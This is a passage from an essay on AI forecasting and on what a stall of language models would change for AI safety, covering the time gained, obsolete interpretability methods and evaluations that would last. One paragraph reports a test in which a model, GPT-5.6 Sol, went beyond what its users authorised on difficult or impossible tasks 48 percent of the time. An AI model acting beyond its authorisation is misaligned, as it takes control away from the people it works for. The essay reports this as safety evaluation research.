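A weakness of arguments like Vinge's, however, is that it is hard to say what would count against them. They don't depend on a particular method, so the failure of every method so far wouldn't refute them. Part of Vinge's forecast will soon be testable because he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Without a date, the argument that somebody will eventually succeed can justify preparing for the danger, but not believing that it is close.

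### What the end of the route would change

If language models stalled for good and another method later replaced them, the main benefit for safety would be time. After expert systems, the gap before another method took over ranged from about five years in speech recognition to about 25 in image recognition. A delay of 25 years could be very valuable because changes to laws, professions and public institutions usually take years. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

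The next delay could be shorter, though, because language models might help find their own successor. Expert systems contributed little to the methods that replaced them. Language models can already write software and prove difficult theorems, and a stall would not take those abilities away. A laboratory could use thousands of copies of a stalled model to test ideas for a new kind of AI. How much this helped would depend on whether a computer could check the missing idea.

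Some safety work would also lose its value. MYCIN's WHY command was good for inspecting a program made of rules, but it would be useless for a neural network. Similarly, studying the internal workings of language models, or reading the reasoning they write out before answering, might not work on whatever comes next.

Work on an AI's behaviour is more likely to last. The blinded trial that compared MYCIN with physicians could have tested a language model just as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond what its users have authorised when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Researchers could give the same test to an AI built on a different principle, though the training that made GPT-6 Astra pass might be of no use for that AI.

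The replacement would probably also be more capable, since it would have to be better than language models at the broad range of work they already do. People worried about highly capable AI would then face a stronger system that they understood less well. If no replacement appeared, the delay could last much longer, but a new idea might revive language models at any time.
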